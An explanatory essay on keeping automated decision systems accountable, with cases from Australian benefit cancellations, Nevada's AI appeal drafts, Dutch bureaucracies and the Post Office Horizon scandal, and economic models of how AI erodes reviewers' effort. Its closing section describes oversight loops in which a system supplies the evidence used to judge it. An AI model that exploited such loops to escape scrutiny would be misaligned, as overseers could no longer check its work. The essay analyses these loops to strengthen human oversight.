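# Keeping automated decision systems in governments and firms accountable to people

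## What accountability requires, and what changes when software decides

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or largely determines a decision about people. Public bodies use these systems to decide benefit claims and to advise on the release of prisoners. Companies use them to sort job applications, price insurance and approve loans. The software may be a short list of rules, a statistical formula, or an AI model that drafts the ruling. The deployer is the body that uses the system to decide, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies it. A government department that writes its own software is both.

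People have long been able to hold officials and companies accountable for their decisions by asking for reasons, appealing, complaining to an ombudsman, suing, or voting a government out. Nearly all of these methods depend on the assumption that a person made the decision and can talk about it. Automated systems weaken that assumption, some much more than others.

### Accountability as a relationship

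The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Subjects no longer account to the king in this way; instead, the authorities account to citizens. Bovens was writing about the European Union and thought the term had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined it narrowly. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

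This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but nobody has held it to account unless a specific forum examines the code and can demand answers. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not occur. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

For example, a woman leaves her job because the work is damaging her back, and applies for unemployment benefit. A caseworker refuses her claim because she resigned and the rules exclude people who resign without good cause. The caseworker and the agency are the actor, and an appeal tribunal is the forum. The agency has to give reasons, so the refusal letter sets out the facts and the rule. At the hearing, the tribunal asks about the doctor's note in the file. The caseworker may reply that the note was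 too vague, or admit missing it, and the tribunal can weigh either answer. It then passes judgment and, if the refusal was wrong, orders the agency to pay. Within the agency, a caseworker whose decisions are often reversed can also lose a promotion. If the rule itself is at fault, the minister answers for it in parliament.

If software decides the claim instead, the woman picks "resigned" from a menu on an online form, the program rejects the claim, and an employee sends the letter.

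The agency still owes her an explanation, but knowledge of the reasons is now split among several people. The official who wrote the rule may have left, a programmer at the vendor turned it into code, and the employee who sends the letter sees only the result.

Software weakens questioning more. If the tribunal asks why the doctor's note carried no weight, the true answer may be that the form had no place for it, and nobody at the hearing made that decision. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) describe a similarly placed personnel officer in a public body, who ranks job applicants with rating software under time pressure and after poor training. The officer truthfully says that the rating seemed the fairest and most accurate method available, but doesn't know that the software is unsuited to that post or why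 it ranked people as it did. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable questioner should accept this answer, and that blaming the officer would not make it adequate. A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation from the officer but not from the manager who pushed the tool or the company that designed it.

Judgment changes least when software decides, since a tribunal can still read the file and reverse a refusal. But a caseworker's mistake mostly affects that caseworker's own cases, while a mistake in the program recurs in every similar claim, including those of people who never appeal.

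Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that bureaucracies discipline their staff through things people care about, such as job rank, income and staying out of jail. Software has no such stakes, so a penalty has to reach a person or organisation behind it. They call an arrangement in which no one is held responsible an "ethics sink", and insist that such sinks result from design decisions about the technology and the institution. On their view, an agency that ends up with one has been negligent and cannot claim that AI made it unavoidable.

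### Cancelled payments in Australia

These gaps can arise without advanced AI. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who repeatedly miss required tasks, such as appointments, can lose their income support. At the last stage, an employee of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the employee finds none and records the failure, the computer system cancels the payment automatically.

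Until April 2022, the software's automatic cancellation of payments matched the statute, which required the decision-maker to impose a penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so somebody had to consider whether cancellation was the right response when, for example, a person missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day. The agencies did not change the software. By July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful in its report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

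Nobody could give reasons for choosing cancellation over something milder, because nobody had made that choice. The department told the Ombudsman that its policy team had thought the legal team understood the automation, while the legal team had thought the policy team understood what the amendment implied. Australian social security law treats a decision by the computer as a decision of the department's Secretary, so it was always clear who was formally accountable, but the Secretary could not give reasons for the choice either.

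The loss fell first on job seekers, whose payments the Ombudsman describes as already below the poverty line. The Ombudsman could find fault and recommend changes. The employment department (DEWR) later published *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which announced funding in December 2025 for safeguards and targeted compensation, so taxpayers also bear part of the cost.

The software was only partly to blame. The department believed that the amendment only described existing practice, and staff working on paper might well have kept cancelling as before. But a caseworker who noticed the new "may" could have acted on it, while the program had no step at which anyone could do so.

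### Four kinds of system

The Australian software is of the oldest kind, which applies fixed rules written by people. A phone company uses the same method when it automatically cuts off customers after a set number of unpaid bills. The reasons for any result are in the code, and someone with access and patience can trace them.

To produce a statistical score, a program finds a formula that fits the outcomes of past cases. The formula then gives each new person a number, such as an estimated chance of failing to repay a loan. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, writes that algorithms are used to decide which prisoners go free on probation and who gets a loan or mortgage. Public authorities and lenders still rely on scores in 2026. When the formula comes from machine learning, Johnson notes, even its programmers may not know exactly how it achieves its results. A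 loan officer may then be able to report little more than that an applicant fell below the cut-off.

Language models are trained on enormous quantities of writing to generate text. In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was rolling one out for appeals against unemployment benefit decisions. According to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Arab Times, the tool costs $2.6 million and had been delayed by disappointing accuracy. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explained that the state adapts a Google model to retrieve material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and to base its output on that material. The model reviews the hearing transcript and drafts a decision, which a person must verify. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers,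 faster*, an opinion column hostile to the project, objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know about the tool. Companies use the same kind of model to summarise job applications and draft replies to complaints. The model's draft contains reasons, but they are not necessarily a record of how the program reached the outcome.

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to take many steps towards a goal. It might look up a record, request a missing document, compare the two and approve a payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reports that agents in government are taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation, but this trade publication's summary is weak evidence of how much the agents decide by themselves. Retailers use agents to handle refund requests from the first message to the payment. A forum has trouble finding where an agent's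 decision was made, because a date misread at the second step can determine the result long before anything that looks like a ruling.

All four kinds involve much the same parties. In Nevada the affected person is the claimant, the reviewing employee is whoever verifies the draft, the deployer is the state agency and the vendor is Google. Courts hear challenges to decisions. A regulator, such as a data protection authority, supervises many deployers at once. The legislature writes the law and questions the agency, and some Nevada lawmakers already have doubts about the tool's transparency. In Bovens's terms, the deployer is usually the actor and the others are its forums. Each forum applies its own standards, so a court may accept a refusal that a legislature finds scandalous. The reviewing employee's position is the oddest, because this person may have the right to decide but little control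 over the outcome, and has to check the work of a program that cannot answer questions as a colleague would.

### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers create four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four and concludes that machine learning has made them higher.

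The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a program that no one is plainly to blame when it does harm. In 1996 the contributors were teams of engineers inside a company and outside suppliers of modules, and the fault might also lie in the hardware. The Australian cancellations fit this pattern, though they involved no machine learning. With machine learning, one group chooses the problem and the data, another trains the model, another tests it, and another monitors it in use. Many deployers also start from a large technology company's general-purpose model, which many people helped to build. Nevada's tool is built this way. If it misstates a rule, the fault could lie in Google's model, the state's database or the employee's check. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such faults as a technical challenge that people can meet.

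Nissenbaum's "bugs" are errors that developers present as an inevitable hazard of programming for which nobody is accountable. Calling an error a bug was often just an excuse, but the excuse has become more plausible because a statistical model is bound to get some cases wrong. In the 2022 paper's example, a program detects tumours with 94 percent accuracy, and its makers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6 percent. At the same error rate, an agency deciding 10,000 benefit claims would give 600 people a wrong decision that it could call normal.

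The scapegoat barrier is the habit of blaming the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues find the habit even in the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", which shifts responsibility from the people who build and run a system to the system itself. Mathematics can also be used to deflect blame. Once a model performs within its stated margin of error, the margin starts to look like a fact of nature, although people chose to accept it. When critics found racial bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to a measure on which its tool showed no bias.

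Ownership without liability means that the software industry claims strong property rights in its products but disclaims responsibility for what they do. It first did this through licence terms that customers accept when they open the package. The revised version adds vendors who cite trade secrecy to refuse independent auditors. Such refusals help explain why so many of the best-documented cases come from government. It also adds makers who blame the human user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance feature. An employee who reviews automated decisions in a benefits office could be blamed in the same way.

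Cooper and colleagues argue from concepts and examples. They do not measure how often each barrier defeats a real complaint, and they offer a counterexample themselves. Researchers could have dismissed discrimination by machine-learning models as an unavoidable error, but many came to expect developers to find it and correct for it. Whether an error counts as inevitable therefore depends partly on what other people will tolerate.

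### Why institutions automate

The usual case for automation is that human decision-makers are often prone to error and bias, as Johnson acknowledges, and that algorithms do better in some settings. Two caseworkers can treat the same claim differently, as can one caseworker on different days, while a program with fixed rules will not. Schmitz and Bryson connect this consistency with the sociologist Max Weber's ideal of a bureaucracy that works as predictably as a machine. They think well-designed AI could make an agency more transparent as well as faster, because digital systems can keep complete, searchable records, but they add that a digital system will not necessarily keep them.

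Consistency also has a drawback. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that a public service is steadier when its staff differ in moral outlook, because they correct one another and some will question a bad instruction. Replacing many caseworkers with one program removes that variety. The Australian system applied a repealed rule with perfect consistency.

Speed and cost are the reasons officials give most readily, but firm numbers are scarce. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that a US State Department official estimates the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average. That would be a twentieth of a forty-hour week, which is a lot across a large department. However, the estimate comes from inside the organisation that runs the tool, and it covers only staff time, not whether decisions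 improved. Mistakes can also reduce such savings. According to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, a member of Congress said that some employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs report incorrect information from their claims-processing technologies.

Rising caseloads add to the pressure to automate, and AI is probably responsible for some of the rise. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which AI tools had helped the public swamp a service with requests. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. The evidence is only suggestive, because just some of the surges in the data began around ChatGPT's release in 2022. Fees are among the quickest remedies, but they can shut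 out the people who most need the service. An agency that wants to avoid fees and cannot hire more staff has an obvious reason to automate its handling of requests.

Staff cuts also make human oversight harder to maintain. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking about IT work rather than decisions on benefits. He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. If those reports become the main evidence of the agents' performance, the department will be judging the system by its own output. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with Rojas about people in the loop and compared the situation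 to giving a gun to a child, where whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences.

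## When a system advises and when it decides

An employee who checks one of Nevada's draft rulings has the right to reject it. The usefulness of that right depends on how often the employee knows enough about the case to exercise it. By the 1990s, economists had terms for this problem in cases where a human subordinate knew more than the supervisor.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its examples involve only people. Shareholders have formal power over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp projects proposed by the company's divisions.

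A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But if she has not looked into the alternatives, her own pick could easily turn out worse, so she approves the proposal as long as the two of them want roughly similar things. In the model, each tries to learn what the possible projects are worth and learns either everything or nothing. Suppose the boss succeeds in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate in 90 percent. The boss chooses for herself in her 20 percent. In another 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), only the subordinate is informed, and the boss approves the subordinate's favourite even though she could reject it. In the remaining 8 percent, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

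Subordinates gain more real authority when their boss has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors share the oversight. For example, company directors who look into nothing until the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. Aghion and Tirole argue that some of this can be useful, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. They show that, in one sense, the best organisation is always overloaded.

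When an office routinely approves its staff's proposals, it gives up some control but encourages them to look for good answers. A program's search for good answers doesn't depend on encouragement, so an office that rubber-stamps its output loses control without gaining initiative. With software, the reviewer's effort is what matters.

### What a better AI does to human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, revised the 1997 model to focus on that effort. In one of their examples, a hiring manager works with an AI. One applicant is best for the company and another is the manager's favourite. Leaving the post open is a neutral option. The remaining applicants would be such bad hires that nobody wants to choose without knowing which applicant is which.

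The AI identifies the company's best applicant with probability E, and otherwise finds nothing. The manager learns about the applicants with probability e, which also measures the manager's effort. This effort reduces the manager's payoff by g(e), which rises at an increasing rate as e rises. The manager gains b from hiring their favourite applicant and βb from hiring the AI's choice, where β is at most 1. When β is 1, the AI's choice suits the manager perfectly.

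If the manager has the final say, the most worthwhile amount of effort satisfies

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort, and the left-hand side is what that effort brings. A manager who learns about the applicants gets b. One who doesn't can still fall back on the AI, which is worth Eβb on average, so only the difference is worth working for. If the AI has the final say, the condition becomes

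(1 − E)b = g′(e)

because the manager's knowledge now counts only when the AI has found nothing. Since β cannot exceed 1, the manager works at least as hard with the final say as without it. Both left-hand sides shrink as E rises, so a better AI reduces human effort whoever decides.

To see how large the effect can be, let g(e) = e²/2, a form that Athey and colleagues use, so that g′(e) = e. If b = 1, β = 0.9 and the manager is in charge, effort is 1 − 0.9E.

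| AI's chance of finding the right option (E) | Manager's effort, and chance of choosing from own knowledge (e) | Chance that the manager adopts the AI's choice | Chance that nobody finds anything | AI's share of the choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 29% |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.576 | 0.144 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.812 | 0.043 | 85% |

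The manager keeps formal authority in every row. From the top row to the bottom, effort falls from 0.55 to 0.145, and the share of hires the AI picks rises from 29 to 85 percent. If the company gave the AI the final say instead, effort would be lower, at 0.5 in the top row and 0.05 in the bottom row.

The company can also end up worse off with an AI than without one. Suppose the manager's favourite is worth 90 percent as much to the company as its own best applicant. Without an AI, the manager always investigates, and the company gets 90 percent of the best possible value. With an AI at E = 0.5, the company gets only 72 percent, because the manager investigates less and the AI doesn't fully make up for it. The company gets back to 90 percent only when E reaches 0.9. The manager always investigates here only because the numbers are so simple, but Athey and colleagues show more generally that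 an organisation may prefer a weaker AI to the best one available. This can happen even when the employee and the organisation want exactly the same thing, if effort drops sharply enough.

The model distinguishes four kinds of AI. A "replacement" AI is good enough to make the decision itself, while an "augmentation" AI helps a person who still makes the decision. An "unreliable" AI has the final say, but the organisation deliberately leaves it weaker than it could be so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic" AI makes recommendations that the employee dislikes, which motivates the employee to investigate. Miller (2020), explaining the model for Stanford's business school, gives the example of managers who prefer applicants who look like them. An unbiased AI might provoke these managers into reading every application so that they could still argue for their favourites, in which case they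 would work harder without making the company's hiring any fairer.

### Where the model stops

Athey and colleagues offer theory without data, and the percentages in the table follow from assumed numbers. The largest limit is that, in the basic version, the AI serves the organisation and finds either the organisation's best option or nothing. A manager who accepts the AI's choice unread therefore does no harm, and inattention matters only when the AI finds nothing. A benefits office employs reviewers largely for a case this version leaves out, in which the software gives a definite but wrong answer.

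In an extension of the model, the AI sometimes recommends a worse option. People with the final say then put in more effort, because they have more reason to check an unreliable source. But this result assumes that they know how often the AI errs, and a caseworker may have no idea. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, also suggest that people adjust their effort to the AI's reliability much less closely than the model predicts.

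*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. In the model, AI improves the work of people who can check reliably. Others hand over too much and produce worse work than before, even though their choices are sensible given the effort involved. This result is also theoretical, but it fits the reviewer's position better because checking can fail in this model.

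Both accounts leave out the claimant. Athey and colleagues use "the best option" to mean the best option for the organisation. If a department gained from refusing valid claims, an AI that reliably found grounds for refusal would, in their terms, serve it well. A reviewer with some sympathy for claimants would count as poorly aligned, and under their model the department would do better to give that reviewer less authority.

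### How the Dutch grants office lost its caseworkers

The Dutch student grants office went through most of this shift in about thirty years. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses its history to describe three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and have plenty of room for judgement. The earlier grants officers knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. But they could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

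The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But a program could print letters only if the possible outcomes were fixed, which meant fixing the questions too, so each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A new law in 1986 confirmed the change to what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, in which clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

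From the late 1990s, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, staff design and manage the systems and answer questions from the public, but they handle individual cases only when someone complains.

Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning. A prosecutor could lower the fine, for example if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing, and a judge could hear the case if the driver still refused to pay. Then cameras replaced most of the officers, and a central office sent out fixed fines without human intervention. Under the new law, drivers could no longer get a fine reduced because a sign had been missing.

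Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this. Software isn't influenced by what an official might notice from the window, such as who came by car. They also cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions became legally sounder with full support from expert systems (programs that apply coded rules). But discretion had moved to the designers, who had to decide what a vague term in the statute meant before they could write the code. Their reading then applied to everyone. The administrative court later rejected the grants system designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses.

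Bovens and Zouridis drew their evidence from two Dutch agencies that handled huge numbers of similar cases. They expected automation to be easy where the law has an if-then structure, and much harder where it lists interests that an official must weigh. Language models have weakened that restriction, since Nevada's tool can draft reasons for a ruling without anyone first reducing the law to a decision tree. More of the work that Bovens and Zouridis left with officials can therefore be automated, as student grants were.

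### Competence and control

An agency may still want its authority back. *Competence versus control*, by Abbott and co-authors, explains why this is difficult. Most governing goes through intermediaries. Economists usually treat this as an information problem, in which the intermediary knows more and can exploit it, but Abbott and co-authors think the deeper problem is power. A capable intermediary has leverage over the body it works for because it can create benefits that nobody else can, or cause trouble. A governor who tightens control reduces that leverage but also limits what the intermediary can do, a tradeoff they call the governor's dilemma.

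Nevada could have limited its tool to finding the relevant statute and earlier rulings, which an employee can check quickly. Drafting the whole decision saves much more time, but the employee then has to judge a finished argument, and the agency has more to lose if the tool goes away. This dependence gives leverage to the vendor and the few employees who understand the system, and refusing the tool's advice becomes less practical as the tool becomes more useful.

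### Telling a servant from a master

A servant system gives advice that people can and do refuse, while a master system settles the outcome in practice, even where a person signs the decision. The theory and the Dutch history suggest five things to look for when working out which kind an office has, since an organisation chart won't show it.

The first things to examine are the goal and the list of possible outcomes, because whoever writes that list has settled much of the decision before the reviewer sees the case. Australia's program, for example, offered only cancellation. A language model's limits are harder to inspect because they come partly from the vendor's training. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation delegates judgement to a model whose vendor has already limited what it will recommend.

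Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue with monitoring. Each dilemma offered one option in line with values that vendors train for, such as safety or honesty, and another that favoured profit or efficiency. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and counted how often this reversed a model's majority answer. A version of Meta's Llama model without the vendor's later training reversed its majority answer in 67 percent of the eligible tests. The version with that training did so in about 9 percent, a small GPT-5 model in 25 percent and a small Claude model in under 2 percent.

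Many people will be glad that a model keeps advising the factory to halt production, but the training also changed whose interests the model put first. Asked to rank five groups, the untrained Llama put shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers first 8 percent. After training, the figures were 28 and 42 percent. A company that adopted the trained model would get those priorities without having chosen them. Park used small models, simple prompts and dilemmas about business strategy, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a benefits office. Before buying a system, an office can at least run the same kind of test by giving it cases that should come out differently and checking whether they do.

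The reviewer also needs independent evidence of whether a decision was right, meaning information that the system under review did not produce or select. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who learns nothing for herself approves whatever she receives, and an employee who sees only a score or a summary will tend to do the same. Nevada's reviewer can go back to the hearing transcript, but that doesn't help if the quota leaves time to read only the draft.

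The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest item on the list for offices to measure, but it is also easy to misread. A rate of 1 percent could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking its outputs. The rate is more informative when compared with an independent estimate of the system's error rate. If a system is wrong in 6 percent of cases and reviewers override 1 percent, they are missing at least five of every six errors. A high override rate shows that people are making the decisions, but they may still decide badly, as with Miller's biased hiring managers.

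Reviewers usually find it harder to reject a system's output than to accept it. Accepting may take one click, while rejecting may require a written justification, a supervisor's approval and twenty minutes that the daily target doesn't allow for. A new caseworker may also hesitate to contradict a system on which the department has just spent millions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in rank, skill or experience so wide that the junior person keeps quiet. The paper is mainly about AI agents that hand tasks to one another, but the term fits the caseworker well. It also points to ride-hailing and logistics companies, whose software assigns workers their tasks and sets the measures of their performance, and so is in effect senior to them.

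Finally, could the office stop using the system? *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models the final recommendation as a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated reference process. The AI's weight can range from one, which is full delegation, to zero, where the organisation falls back on the reference. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting the weight as evidence came in did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile, but a simpler rule that cut the AI's weight at once did better when the AI was persistently poor.

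The formula does not carry over to most benefit decisions, because nobody can average a granted claim with a refused one. But an office still needs a working alternative to the automated system. Once it has lost the people who could decide claims by hand, it can no longer reduce the system's influence to zero.

### Five systems compared

The Dutch grants, the Dutch fines, the Australian cancellations and the Nevada drafts are four cases for these tests. The fifth is a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores phone reports of suspected child neglect. Hotline staff see the score and decide whether to send an investigator. In the tool's first years, staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University researchers cited by the Associated Press in 2022.

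| System | Goal and options | What else the reviewer knows | Override rate | Cost of refusing | Can the office withdraw it? | Servant or master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants, early 1980s | Designers turned the ministry's rules into code; the officer accepts or rejects one proposal | Probably little beyond the standard form | No figure, but apparently close to zero | Unknown | With difficulty, as the number of applicants had grown | Master, though advisory on paper |
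| Dutch speeding fines, from 1990 | The law fixes the amount and the program issues the fine | Nobody reviews the case unless the driver appeals | Zero before an appeal | Falls on the driver, who has to appeal | Only by bringing back officers and prosecutors | Master, openly |
| Australian payment cancellations, 2022 to 2024 | The program allows only cancellation, though the law allows more | The person's reasons for missing the task | Zero once the employee records the failure | The program has no step for refusal | Yes: the department paused it in July 2024 | Master of the penalty; the employee still judges the excuse |
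| Nevada appeal drafts, 2026 | The state supplies the legal database; Google's model drafts the ruling | The hearing transcript, if there is time to read it | Unknown | The employee has to redo the draft | Yes, while staff can still write rulings themselves | Could become either |
| Allegheny neglect scores, first years | The county chose what to predict; staff choose whether to investigate | The caller's own account | About a third | Setting aside the highest scores takes a supervisor | Yes: staff screened calls before the tool existed | Servant |

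The Dutch grants officers and the Allegheny hotline staff both received a computer's assessment and formally had the right to reject it. The hotline staff had also heard from the caller, while twenty years of standardisation at the grants office had removed whatever an officer might know about a student. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that independent information matters more than the wording of the job description. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court similarly looked beyond formal roles when it examined the staff who approved Uber's dismissals of drivers.

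The tests can also give different results for the same system. Australia's program left no discretion over the penalty, yet the department was able to pause it. Employees had real authority to decide whether a person had a reasonable excuse, but none over the next step. Labeling the whole system as advising or deciding would hide the step where the unlawful decisions were made.

Whether Nevada's tool advises or decides depends on how the agency runs its reviews, which can change within months. If the agency gives reviewers time to read transcripts and records how often they change a draft, the tool may continue only to advise. If it raises the number of rulings each employee must approve, the same software could end up deciding cases without any change to the code or the law.

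### Were states and companies already machines?

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, dates the loss of human control much earlier. He argues that states and corporations are artificial decision-makers with superhuman powers, and that people have been building them since the seventeenth century. They can outlive their members, and they work more or less regardless of who staffs them. The same basic design has made countries as different as Denmark and South Korea rich, but states and corporations have also produced colonial exploitation and global wars. Runciman calls their rise the First Singularity, after the futurists' term for a moment when machines transform human life.

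Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton at the start of *Leviathan* in 1651. In a public conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023), Runciman explains that Hobbes's machine takes in human decisions and produces results that are no longer human in quality. He also mentions the common experience of leaving a meeting and wondering how the group reached its conclusion. Kuipers had already argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) that a corporation meets a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, since it solves problems and decides how best to reach its goals.

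If Runciman is right, people have long had to control decision-makers with no conscience, such as states and corporations, and some of the same methods may work on AI. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a sympathetic review, Smith takes the book's main lesson to be that states and corporations are both a model for understanding AI and the best available means of restraining it.

The obvious reply is that these older machines, states and corporations, ran on human judgement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, describes corporations as groups of people whose decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly says that the law ties responsibility to identifiable people even when it treats a company as a person. In *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, a hostile review of Runciman's book, Eagleton (2023) complains that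 the book never properly defines "artificial", and denies that the state was ever so independent of people, since it served a particular class. Runciman accepts part of the reply, writing that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human origins, though he believes thinking machines may change this.

Nobody chose the Australian cancellations, so not every decision can be traced to someone who made it. But the reply depends only on the weaker claim that, in an institution staffed by people, someone at each step might notice a problem and refuse to go on. Under the old Dutch traffic law, a driver with a good excuse could explain it to a police officer, then a prosecutor, then a judge. After 1990, nobody heard the excuse unless the driver appealed.

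## How a system comes to supply the evidence by which it is judged

When a driver appeals against a speed-camera fine, the main evidence is often the camera's own reading. If an outside laboratory tested the camera last month, the judge has some reason to believe the reading. If the police can offer only the camera's internal log showing no faults, everything the judge knows about the camera comes from the camera. This is a self-referential loop, in which the evidence for judging a system comes from that system or from something that depends on it.

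Loops are easy to miss because they can contain a lot of checking. Suppose an employee in a benefits office reviews each decision by reading only the program's summary of the claim, a manager reads monthly error reports that count the employee's corrections, and an auditor visits once a year to read those reports. If the summary leaves out a doctor's note, none of them will find out.

### Tracing the evidence

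Drawing the checks as a chain makes a loop easier to find. The chain starts at the decision and runs backwards through the evidence:

1. State what somebody needs to know, such as whether a refusal was right or how often the program makes mistakes.
2. List everyone whose job is to check this, including reviewing employees, managers, auditors and appeal bodies.
3. Write down what each of them looks at in practice. Leave out anything that they have a right to request but never see.
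4. For each item, ask who or what produced it, and who or what chose it.
5. If the item relies on another record, repeat step 4 for that record.
6. Stop when the path reaches either the system itself or independent evidence.

The chain is sound if it ends in independent evidence, and circular if every path leads back to the system.

Step 4 covers how evidence is selected, because genuine evidence can still mislead. For example, if a program sends an auditor the 200 original claim files it was least confident about, the auditor will learn a lot about those claims but won't see the mistakes the program made confidently. People and other programs can also be part of the loop, as when a vendor's engineer vouches for a system after reading only its logs, or when one AI model grades another that learned from the same data.

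A sound review process may also cover very few cases. If a tribunal hears 2 of every 100 refusals and examines the original documents, those 2 claimants get an independent check, but the other 98 decisions may still rest on evidence the system itself supplied.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices. From the late 1990s they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure for what should be there. If the branch held £20,000 and Horizon's figure was £26,000, either £6,000 had gone missing or Horizon had the wrong total. The subpostmaster could check the cash independently, but the figure for what should be there came only from Horizon.

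The Post Office generally blamed subpostmasters for shortfalls. Some made up the difference from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. Its investigators worked from Horizon's records, and when a defendant blamed the software, Fujitsu staff defended it.

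Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that Horizon was at fault. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system, the jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon. The verdict had become a reason to trust Horizon's figures, even though it depended on them.

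Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, recounted this history in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The repeal left a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes.

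A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. According to Computer Weekly, defendants had to explain to a jury what was wrong with Horizon when they could only point to the shortfalls they had experienced. Horizon had produced those shortfalls, so even the defence relied on the output of the system it was disputing.

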